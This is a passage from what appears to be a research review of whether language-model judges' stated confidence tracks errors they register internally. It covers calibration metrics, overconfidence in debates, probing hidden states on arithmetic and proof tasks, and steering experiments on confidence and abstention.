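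With the numeric prompt, AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. That is better than guessing, but the stated numbers can still be nearly useless. For example, suppose a judge rates 1,000 arguments, of which 300 are flawed, and only ever writes "100% sound" or "80% sound". It writes "80% sound" for 60 of the flawed arguments and 14 of the sound ones.

| The judge writes | Sound | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
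| 100% sound | 686 | 240 | 26% |
| 80% sound | 14 | 60 | 81% |

A flawed argument is 18 percentage points more likely than a sound one to get the lower number, 80 (20% against 2%). With only two values, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half that difference, or 0.59. Of the 74 arguments that get 80, 81% are flawed. The other 926 of the 1,000 arguments get 100, and their chance of a flaw is 26%, only slightly below the 30% known before the judge read anything. Recalibration can make the numbers calibrated by replacing 100 with 74 and 80 with 19, but it can't separate the 240 flawed arguments from the 686 sound ones that share their score. A reviewer who checks every argument with more than a 5% chance of a flaw therefore still has to check all 1,000.

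Cacioli classed all seven models' numbers as "Invalid" using a screen adapted from personality testing. That label depends on a 50% cut-off, and Cacioli has since withdrawn the evidence that the screen predicted how useful a model's confidence would be. The raw counts don't depend on the screen, so they deserve more weight than the label, but they apply only to small models, short trivia answers and a minimal prompt.

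The models seemed to have more information than their stated numbers conveyed. Averaged over the seven models, confidence was lower on questions that more of them got wrong, with a rank correlation of 0.50. Token probabilities predicted almost none of the variation in stated confidence, but stated confidence barely varied, so there was little to predict.

### Betting on a debate

Most tests of calibration require knowing which answers were right. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) avoided this by having models argue against each other. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, held 60 three-round debates on six policy questions. After each of its speeches, a model privately wrote its chance of winning, from 0 to 100.

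Exactly one side wins each debate, so half of all debaters win, and calibrated probabilities of winning must average 50%. The models' probabilities averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, when neither side had seen its opponent's case. The average rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches.

These averages also set a minimum for the calibration error. Because the ECE ignores the direction of each group's gap, it can't be smaller than the overall gap. It was therefore at least 0.23 at the opening and 0.33 at the close, whichever side won each debate. The AI judges that Prasad and Nguyen used to pick winners often disagreed, but their verdicts don't affect these minimums. Like the ECE, however, this method would find no error in models that always wrote 50.

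In 61.7% of the 60 debates, both sides ended by giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. This can happen in a single debate, although Prasad and Nguyen call it mathematically impossible. Neither side had seen the other's latest speech, and two honest forecasters with different information can both think they are ahead. They can't do so on average over many debates, so the overall average is better evidence.

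Models were less overconfident when they debated copies of themselves and knew that their opponents were equally capable, but their average confidence still began at 64.1% and rose to 75.2%. When the prompt also told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average began at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%, so they may have repeated the number at first and then drifted away from it. Both sides finished with confidence above 50% in 61.7% of all 240 debates across the study's four set-ups, which is coincidentally the same figure as before.

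Two features of the design could have inflated the numbers. The prompt told models to think of their bets as dollar amounts, which are not probabilities. The models were also rating their own side rather than judging someone else's argument. College debaters in an earlier study were overconfident too, with an average of 65%.

A purported proof of a claim and a purported proof of its negation can't both be sound. A judge that gives each an 80% chance of being sound has made a mistake, and a user can see this without knowing which proof is flawed.

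When the prompt told models to consider both why they would win and why their opponent could, their confidence rose by only 3 percentage points over the debate, instead of 10 or 11.

### Reasoning and larger models

Reasoning before answering improves how well a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more reliably than it improves calibration. Podolak and Verma tested DeepSeek-R1-32B on 270 questions about facts and mathematics, and controlled how long it reasoned by cutting it off or adding the word "Wait" to make it continue. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, while accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On purely factual questions, the AUROC rose even though accuracy did not, so the model was getting better at detecting its errors. Yet it still stated about 80% confidence in its wrong answers,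 compared with 95% in its right ones.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that models not trained to reason also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of slow, exploratory thinking. But reasoning does not guarantee good calibration. One of the seven models in the saturation study was a small reasoning model, and its numbers clustered at the top of the scale like those of the other six.

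ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested fifteen larger models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they had written and kept private. The best were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with a Brier score of 0.103. Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, so always writing 76 would have given it 0.182 (0.76 × 0.24). Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often, 83% of the time, so its constant would have scored 0.143 and its stated numbers added less. Opus 4.6 used the whole scale, and its higher numbers went with higher accuracy.

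This is a clear improvement on the saturated models, though the test made it easier. A quarter of the questions asked for details that only someone present could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model can identify such a question, for which it should write 25, before trying to answer it. The difficulty of judging an argument is rarely this obvious, since a proof with one subtle false step looks much like a sound one.

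Larger and newer models did not always state good probabilities. Five of the fifteen models did worse than guessing at random and always writing 25, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, did worst at 0.367. Almost all of the numbers it stated were near 25 or between 80 and 100. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121.

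Even a good stated number may add little to other evidence. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) combined stated confidence with two scores computed from the text of the reasoning, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on medical, scientific and general exam questions. Stated confidence added information beyond those two scores in only 6 of 18 settings.

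### When the rated item is an argument

In the saturation study and the results in the last subsection, the models rated their own answers to factual, mathematical or multiple-choice questions, rather than arguments. Grading is closer to judging arguments, because the model has to assess someone else's text. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues had seven open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, decide whether students' science answers met a point in a marking scheme.

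Stated confidence in these verdicts had an average ECE of 0.166, better than agreement among five repeated verdicts (0.229) or token probability (0.235). But it was poor at separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.64 when averaged over small or large models. About 74% of the verdicts were right, so a constant confidence of 0.74 would have had a Brier score of about 0.19, better than the stated numbers' average of 0.223. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an ECE of 0.100 and a Brier score of 0.180.

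Newer judges respond well to a more elaborate prompt. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) added the sentence "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and told the judge to argue for both verdicts before choosing. On checks of whether a text is faithful to its sources, this cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. The newer models kept their accuracy under this prompt, but the older group, which included GPT-4o, lost some. One of the nine example sets consisted of multi-step reasoning, but Hsiao left out mathematics and so did not test whether the prompt helps a judge of proofs.

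In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models rate proofs, but only their own. The models tried to prove 398 recent theorems from theoretical computer science and stated a confidence between 0 and 1 as they wrote each proof. GPT-5.5 then judged the proofs, and each proof needed two of three votes to be accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort had 18.1% of its proofs accepted and a calibration error of 10.8 percentage points. GPT-5.5 at its highest tested effort had 10.8% accepted and a calibration error of 19.1 points.

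Under Yang and colleagues' formula, a model's average confidence can't differ from its acceptance rate by more than the calibration error. Average confidence was therefore at most 29% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30% for GPT-5.5, so these models were evidently not writing 95 every time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest calibration errors, 1.7 to 2.5 points, but only about 2% of its proofs passed. Yang and colleagues point out that it could have achieved this by giving every proof a confidence near 2%, without knowing which ones were good. They report no AUROC that would show whether it gave good proofs higher confidence. The labels are also another model's verdicts, and a person checked only ten accepted proofs, all of them correct.

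A closely related model did much worse at predicting whether it would succeed at proofs it had yet to write. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state the chance for each. After they removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The stated chances implied that the model would settle about 54 of them, but it settled 9.

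| Stated chance | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC was 0.71, so the ranking was informative, although that figure rests on nine successes, several of which shared a method. The selection of problems probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems it rates highest will tend to pick those it has overrated. Nobody knows how it would have rated the rest. A judge usually doesn't choose its arguments this way, but one source of the errors matters for judging too. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. The conjecture it rated at 90% came down to inequalities that it never managed to prove.

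## Do models register errors that their stated confidence misses?

If a model's stated confidence stays near 95% whether or not a step is wrong, its hidden states may contain no information about the error, or they may contain information that the stated confidence doesn't reflect. Probes can help distinguish these cases. In simple arithmetic, small open models hold information about errors that doesn't show up in their stated confidence. The evidence for harder problems is weaker than it looks from the published AUROCs, because a probe can score well by detecting the problem's difficulty or the text's wording rather than the error.

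### Arithmetic chains with an inserted error

The largest reported gap comes from *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, by Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026). They used a program to generate 500 arithmetic word problems from twelve templates, with two to four steps per problem. For example, a problem might ask for the cost of three $40 shirts at 25% off, and the steps would give the discount per shirt ($10), the new price ($30) and the total ($90).

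The program then made copies of each chain with a wrong value in one step. The value was 1 too high, ten times too large, in the wrong unit, the result of a wrong operation (such as adding instead of multiplying), or based on the wrong percentage (75% instead of 25%). Later steps followed from the wrong value, so a discount of $11 would lead to a price of $29 and a total of $87. This produced 1,400 chains, 900 of them with an error.

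Goel and colleagues had four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters continue such chains. They tested one model both with and without its thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering. They trained a linear probe at every layer to tell chains with an inserted error from clean ones, and computed six measures of uncertainty from the token probabilities. The table gives AUROCs, with the probe applied to the last token.

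| Model | Probe: is there an inserted error? | Same probe: will the error spoil the answer? | Best token-probability measure: is there an inserted error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.993 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.990 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

The probes detected inserted errors almost perfectly, while no token-probability measure exceeded 0.70. When the prompt required a confidence score, the models gave only two extreme values, and high-scoring answers were wrong about as often as low-scoring ones. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models register the errors but do not report them.

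### What the controls leave open

Two controls test whether the probes had memorised their examples. In one, all versions of a problem stayed on the same side of the split between training and test data, and the AUROCs changed by at most 0.003. In the other, the probe was trained on four kinds of error and tested on the fifth. Its AUROC was at least 0.916 in every case. Off-by-one errors were usually the hardest to detect, while wrong units and tenfold errors gave a perfect AUROC.

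Neither control rules out the possibility that wrong values simply look unusual. The held-out problems came from the same twelve templates, which draw prices and percentages from fixed lists, so correct results come from a limited set of numbers. A wrong value may be a number that clean chains rarely contain.

One of the paper's own results suggests that this matters. A probe on the average of all the tokens' hidden states scored about 0.91 at layer 0, before the model had processed the text. At layer 0 each hidden state depends only on its own token, so the average contains little more than how often each token appears. Goel and colleagues attribute the score to earlier processing in the network, but no processing comes before layer 0. A probe on the last token scored 0.5 at layer 0 and about 0.9 one layer later, which would happen if the first layer only gathered the same counts in one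 place.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a probe is evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats a classifier that uses features of the prompt. For example, if a test mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends, a probe could appear to detect wrong answers by detecting recent dates. With the layer-0 score as the baseline for the arithmetic chains, the probe's advantage is about 0.08 instead of 0.49. The remaining gain may well come from checking the arithmetic. Testing the probe on chains in which each number appears as a right result as often as a wrong one would show whether it does.

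### The probe and the number had different targets

The probe's target was an inserted error, whereas the stated confidence was about the final answer. Inserted errors barely changed how often that answer was right. Without thinking, Qwen3 4B answered 29.1% of the clean problems correctly and 27.9% of those with an inserted error, so a perfectly calibrated model that detected every inserted error would have lowered its average confidence by only about one percentage point. The stated scores were poor because a high score didn't mean a better chance of being right, but their failure to track inserted errors is not evidence that the model hid anything.

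The probe's failure to predict spoiled answers has a similar explanation. Every chain with an error had the same label in training, so the probe wasn't trained to rank errors by their consequences. An AUROC near 0.5 shows that this probe doesn't predict spoiled answers, but a probe trained on them might do better. The target was also unusual because an answer counted as spoiled only if the model got the clean version right. Answers that were wrong in both versions therefore counted as not spoiled.

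The sample was also small. The paper mentions 258 outputs per model across three conditions, which implies 86 problems, and the accuracies fit that number (29.1% is 25 of 86). At most about 25 answers per model could have been spoiled, so each failure AUROC could easily be off by 0.1.

Goel and colleagues never asked the models directly whether an earlier step was wrong. The closest they came was adding an instruction to recheck when the probe signalled an error. On 65 chains with Qwen2.5 3B, this changed no answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong. But a model that continues a chain after such an instruction hasn't given a verdict on the earlier steps, and a judge has to give one.

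The thinking-mode result is also doubtful. When Qwen3 4B was allowed to think, its accuracy on chains with errors fell from 27.9% to 1.2%, which Goel and colleagues interpret as a wider gap between knowing and saying. But its accuracy on clean problems also fell, from 29.1% to 12.8%, and its outputs on chains with errors averaged only about 90 tokens. Thinking normally takes far more text, so the software may have cut the model off or failed to find its answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into the same model's reasoning on school mathematics problems, and it still answered 77% of the problems correctly.

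### Scoring both on the final answer

A fairer comparison tests both signals against the same event. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on solutions to 100 mathematics problems, with each solution labelled by whether its final answer was wrong. They then tested several signals on Qwen2.5 3B's solutions to 200 other problems.

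| Signal | AUROC for a wrong final answer |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five sampled solutions | 0.823 |
| Token probability that the answer is true | 0.721 |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 |

Qwen2.5 3B rated its confidence at 4.87 out of 5 on average when it was right and 4.55 when it was wrong. Unlike the stated rating, the probe was trained on labelled examples. But recalibrating the rating on the same examples wouldn't close the gap, because rescaling can't improve how well the rating ranks right answers above wrong ones. On this set of problems, the hidden states contained information that the stated rating lacked. Qwen2.5 3B was the most favourable case, and the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 for the four other models tested on separate problems.

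Stated confidence also usually stays high when a model makes an error, even if the model has to report it at every step. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) collected 2,017 reasoning errors that four open models made on mathematics problems. At a model's first error, its stated confidence was between 95.1% and 99.9%. It dropped by 10 points or more at under 9% of errors in Llama 3.1 8B, and at under 1.6% in the other three models.

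### Difficulty and length can pass for knowledge of errors

A probe that predicts wrong answers may be detecting hard problems rather than errors. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy problems right and 30 of 100 hard ones. A score that only separates easy problems from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.81 for predicting wrong answers, but it does no better than guessing at telling a right solution from a wrong one when both are for the same problem.

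A judge that reports probabilities should use a problem's difficulty as evidence. But its use of difficulty doesn't show whether anything in the model responds to the error itself. Researchers can test for such a response by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

Yuan and colleagues ran this comparison on a small scale. They sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers, which left 13 to 24 problems per model. In four models, wrong solutions got higher error scores than right ones, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.69. The AUROC is about 0.65 for Qwen2.5 3B, the model with the 0.953 result. In a fifth model, which was trained to reason, wrong solutions got lower error scores than right ones, though on only 14 problems.

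Another of their experiments supports this. When the probe chose among twelve solutions to each problem, Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the twelve was right for 88% of the problems, so a probe that could tell right from wrong solutions could have raised accuracy well above 62%.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) separates these influences most carefully. The main model has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs its layers four times for every token. Kirin gave it synthetic logic questions and trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, using only attempts that had not stated an answer by that point. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758 for predicting whether the eventual answer would be right, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

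Kirin then tested whether difficulty could explain this, using 1,164 new questions. Token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as the length of the required proof, reached 0.681. The hidden states alone reached 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the token probabilities and question facts gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.109). Adding them to token probabilities alone had given a gain of 0.153 on the same questions.

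Some signal remained when the question was held fixed. In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. But the wrong answer usually came earlier in the text, and over a larger set of pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer came first and only 52% when it didn't. The probe may have been detecting that the model was about to answer too soon. A simple classifier given only the words of the same 48 tokens did equally well on the 73 pairs (75%), so a careful reader could have got the same information from the text.

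Solution length can mislead in other ways. On the school mathematics problems in Kirin's study, length alone predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.687. A limit of 224 tokens also cut off many answers, which were then marked wrong. Under that limit, 60.6% of answers were marked correct, compared with 94.2% of the answers that the software could read under a limit of 448 tokens. A probe trained on the labels from the 224-token limit would have partly learned to predict which solutions run long.

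### Can a probe find the faulty step?

Someone checking an argument also wants to know where it fails. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model produced 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems.

Subhnil and colleagues' "confidence probe" predicts whether the final answer is right. It had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models and was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was smaller than the 0.05 they had decided beforehand to require. After they removed the influence of length, difficulty and similar variables, the probe's AUROC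 was 0.73 and 0.72, so those variables did not account for all of its success.

To find out why solutions failed, the researchers restarted each failed solution from many points and counted how often the model reached the right answer. In some failures, the model couldn't solve the problem even from the beginning. In others, it could still recover at any point. A third group had a point of no return, a step after which almost no continuation succeeded. For the larger model, the confidence probe rated 81% of the failures with a point of no return as at least 50% likely to be right, compared with 47% of the recoverable ones. Good calibration doesn't prevent such misses, as the example of Judge A showed.

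Locating the point of no return was harder. A probe trained to do this on the smaller model came within two steps in 46.3% of cases. A rule that used only the number of steps, and always placed the point the same fraction of the way through, was that close in 46.9%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs, although an average of five probes beat it by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings. On the larger model, the only probe tested did worse than the rule.

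This doesn't settle whether hidden states mark a false step. The labels were noisy because they came from only 4 to 16 continuations per point, and the stored hidden states sometimes came from an earlier step than intended. The point of no return also may not be the false step, since a model can make a false step and repair it later. For now, the evidence that probes can detect a flawed solution is much stronger than the evidence that they can identify which line is wrong.

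### Decodable information and used information

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract some information from the hidden states, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. The probe's weights belong to the researcher's classifier, and the model's later layers may not combine the same numbers in the same way.

Arithmetic gives the clearest examples of models that contain information about the correct answer but output a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on three-digit addition. The probes could decode both the answer the model was going to give and the correct answer, even when the two differed. Error detectors built on this idea predicted whether the model was right with over 90% accuracy. Addition somewhat favours this method because a sum depends linearly on the numbers added,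 so a linear probe could do some of the adding itself. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of task. When the model output the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked models directly whether a solution was valid, which comes closest to a judge's task. Each solution contained one addition of single-digit numbers, followed by a conclusion. A typical flawed solution adds 5 and 8 to get 16 and concludes that Jane has 16 apples. The test used pairs of one sound and one flawed solution. Qwen2.5 1.5B classified only about 12% of pairs correctly when the flawed solution had the same wrong number in the sum and the conclusion, and about 60% when the two numbers differed.

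The same model always got the sum right when it completed the equation itself. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that its verdict depended on middle layers that compare the two written numbers, while a probe could decode the correct sum only in later layers. When they copied hidden states from layer 22 into layer 1, accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. The model therefore failed to use the decodable sum in its verdict, but could use it when it was available early enough. This is one possible explanation for the wider gap between internal signals and stated numbers.

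Researchers usually test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds by changing the model's hidden states. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model of 3 million parameters to solve number puzzles. By the end of a solution, probes predicted its correctness with an AUROC of about 0.94. But pushing the hidden states in the direction that the probes associated with correctness did not consistently improve the model's reasoning. Yuan and colleagues had similar results with larger models, as did Kirin.

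Such failures are weaker evidence than they appear, because pushing a model towards "correct" can't supply an idea it lacks. Kirin compares this to raising the needle of a fuel gauge, which doesn't fill the tank. A model might use a signal to decide whether to report an error, yet be unable to use it to avoid one. For a model acting as a judge, the relevant test is whether changing the signal changes the verdict.

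Two studies found that models register errors that their stated confidence misses. Phan and colleagues calculated the average difference between hidden states after error-free reasoning and after reasoning with an inserted error from which the model had recovered. They then asked models to identify the wrong step in other solutions. Shifting the hidden states in the direction of this difference raised the share of errors found by about 5 percentage points on one test, and shifting them the opposite way lowered it. Qwen3 4B also rejected more of the sound solutions, so part of the gain may come from a greater tendency to report errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), an internal signal predicted which wrong answers Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 7B would detect, even after accounting for stated confidence. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer,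 restoring the signal also restored error detection. This study used trivia and short language-inference questions, not long arguments.

Results on inserted errors may not apply to errors a model makes itself. In Phan and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their written reasoning still contained the inserted error. When the models made the errors themselves, they recovered in at most about 11% of cases. An inserted error contradicts what the model would otherwise have computed, but often the model can't do any better than its own error. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that even models trained to correct inserted errors did much worse on their own errors. A model that judges other people's arguments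 faces both kinds, since it would have made some of the same errors itself.

### Do models "recognise" their errors?

Evidence from probes is only part of the case for saying that models "recognise" errors they don't report. Some models accept a wrong sum even though they can produce the right one, and some internal signals affect whether a model reports an error. People also recognise things they don't mention, so a model's silence alone doesn't rule out recognition. Theron's experiments suggest that models can act on doubt when they have it. Inserting a stated confidence of 10% instead of 95% at the point of an error raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points.

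Most of the high AUROCs are weak evidence that models register these errors, because they come from tests in which a probe could succeed without any response to the error. Two probes can also give opposite readings of the same hidden states. The confidence probe of Subhnil and colleagues tended to score failures with a point of no return higher than recoverable failures, while a second probe, trained differently, did the reverse, so it would be odd to treat both readings as the model's beliefs. Kirin uses the term "proto-introspection" because nothing in that study shows that the model has access to what the probe reads.

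"Register" is a safer word when a probe can decode information that a reader could not get from the text alone. "Recognise" is better kept for cases where the information also affects what the model says about the argument. By this standard, Qwen2.5 1.5B registered the correct sum but did not recognise the repeated error. The models that continued Goel and colleagues' chains may have registered the inserted errors, although the token counts could explain most of the result. Nobody asked those models about the errors, so it is unknown whether they would have recognised them.

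## Why might the stated number fail to report what the model registers?

There are four main explanations for why a model that registers an error might still write "95% sound". The number may express how likely the model is to stick to its answer. It may depend on a different part of the hidden state than the one that predicts correctness. It may reflect plausibility rather than validity. Or training may not have rewarded the model for reporting doubt. Each explanation has some evidence, but most of it comes from factual questions, and some of it supports weaker conclusions than the papers draw.

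### Willingness to stand by an answer

When a judge writes "90% sound", the number could be an estimate of the chance that the argument is sound, or it could reflect how ready the judge is to pass it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tried to separate these possibilities with a design adapted from animal experiments. In the first stage, a model answered a question. In a separate call, it saw the question and its answer again and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, using either ten labels or a number from 0 to 100. In the second stage, it chose between giving that answer to a user and abstaining. The first stage did not mention this choice.

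Kumaran then used the same confidence rating to predict two things, whether the answer was right and whether the model later abstained, and compared the AUROCs:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the gap averaged 0.16. For token probabilities, the average gap was not distinguishable from zero. One of the larger gaps came from Gemma 4 31B on multiple-choice questions about obscure facts:

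| Signal | AUROC for a correct answer | AUROC for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Token probability | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Stated confidence, shared part removed | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Token probability, shared part removed | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The first two rows alone don't show that the stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model accurately reports its chance of being right and abstains whenever that chance is below 70%. The number predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1, but it can't predict correctness perfectly, because some answers with a 90% chance of being right are wrong.

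Kumaran dealt with this problem by removing what stated confidence and token probability have in common. The method fits a straight line that predicts one from the other and keeps the leftover:

leftover = stated confidence − (a + b × token probability)

The leftover part of stated confidence is high when a model states more confidence than its token probability would suggest. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy reading of the evidence for the answer, this leftover would be noise and would predict neither abstention nor correctness. But in four models that answered without reasoning, it predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64), but not correctness (0.49). When Kumaran reversed the procedure, the leftover part of token probability predicted correctness (median AUROC 0.69).

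This argument has a weakness: if a model abstains when its noisy estimate of correctness is low, the noise affects both the stated number and the decision. For example, a familiar name might make the model overrate an answer. It would then state a high number and commit to the answer, although the familiarity doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. The leftover would predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found, even though the number was still a bad estimate of correctness rather than a measure of something else.

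Kumaran also points out that the leftover sometimes predicted correctness worse than chance, as in the third row of the table, and takes this as evidence against the noisy-estimate account. But the subtraction itself can produce such a reversal. In another test of Gemma 4, 98.6% of the stated numbers were exactly 100, so for nearly all answers the leftover was a constant minus a multiple of the token probability. This reverses the token probability's ranking. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.79 for correctness in that test, and the leftover had 0.215, close to the 0.21 that an exact reversal would give. Stated confidence often takes only a few high values, so the subtraction may also partly explain the milder reversals.

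The hidden states add some support. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's hidden states just after its answer, before it had seen the abstention prompt. A probe predicting whether the model would later abstain had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a probe predicting whether the answer was correct. Some gap is expected, because the model computes the decision, while correctness depends on facts it may not have. Before the model had answered, the abstention probe reached only 0.68, so most of the signal appeared with the answer.

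Kumaran used a steering experiment to test whether this internal state affects the decision. Kumaran took the average hidden state for the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence, subtracted the average for the 100 with the lowest, and removed the component parallel to a similar vector for token probability. Kumaran then added the remaining vector to the hidden states at the end of the abstention prompt on 200 other questions. Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

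At least in this model, stated confidence and the decision therefore share some internal cause that token probability does not capture. The experiment doesn't show whether that cause is a willingness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness. Kumaran did not repeat the test in Gemma 3 27B because the two vectors were too similar to separate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, an earlier paper by Kumaran and others, also found that stated confidence helped predict abstention beyond what token probability predicted. It describes stated confidence and token probability as incomplete readings of a richer internal state.

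The gap also appeared in models that reason before answering. It was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. But in these models, token probability was no longer clearly the better predictor of correctness. Stated confidence was better in four of the seven cases that Kumaran could compare, which makes the gap harder to interpret.

Changing the stakes would test more directly whether a judge's stated numbers reflect its willingness to pass an argument. If missing a flaw becomes twice as harmful, the judge should become less willing to pass the argument, but the probability that the argument is flawed stays the same. Kumaran varied the amount of caution in the abstention prompt, and removing a warning to be careful cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions from 72% to 35%. The confidence ratings came from a separate stage without that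 warning, so we don't know whether it would have changed them too. If a judge's stated numbers stayed the same while its decisions changed with the stakes, it would be hard to argue that the numbers reflect willingness. The explanation would also lose most of its support if stated confidence no longer predicted decisions after controlling for a better measure of the evidence than token probability, such as agreement among repeated answers.

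### Separate internal directions

A model could also contain a good estimate of its accuracy and produce its stated number from something else. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that this is what happens. They describe each signal by a direction, which is a list of weights like those of a probe, and compare two directions u and v by their cosine similarity:

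cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means that the directions are the same, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposite.

Miao and Ungar tested three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about mathematics, academic subjects, trivia and common misconceptions. One prompt asked the model to solve the problem, another asked it to rate its confidence that it could do so from 0 to 100, and a third asked for both. Miao and Ungar trained a linear probe on hidden states from the solving prompt to predict how often the model got each question right in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's predictions correlated with the actual rate at 0.80. They trained a second probe on hidden states from the rating prompt to predict the stated number. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 at every layer.

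Two signals can be correlated even when their weights are perpendicular. For example, a reading that uses only the kitchen thermometer has weights perpendicular to those of a reading that uses only the bedroom thermometer, but with central heating, both rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar partly address this by finding several directions for each signal and measuring the highest correlation between any combination of the first set and any combination of the second. It never exceeded 0.40 and was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers, so the two signals seem to be weakly related.

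The confidence direction does control the stated number. To find this direction, Miao and Ungar compared hidden states for the same question under different instructions, such as one telling the model to assume it was probably wrong. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states one way along the direction lowered its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 18%, and shifting them the other way raised it to 86%. They also improved calibration by choosing each shift to match the accuracy probe's prediction.

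Miao and Ungar calculated one direction from the difference between high and low stated confidence, and another from the difference between high and low accuracy. The cosine similarity between these directions rose to 0.26 in the later layers when Qwen2.5 7B only had to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model treats the effort a hard problem demands as a sign of engagement, which raises its confidence on those problems.

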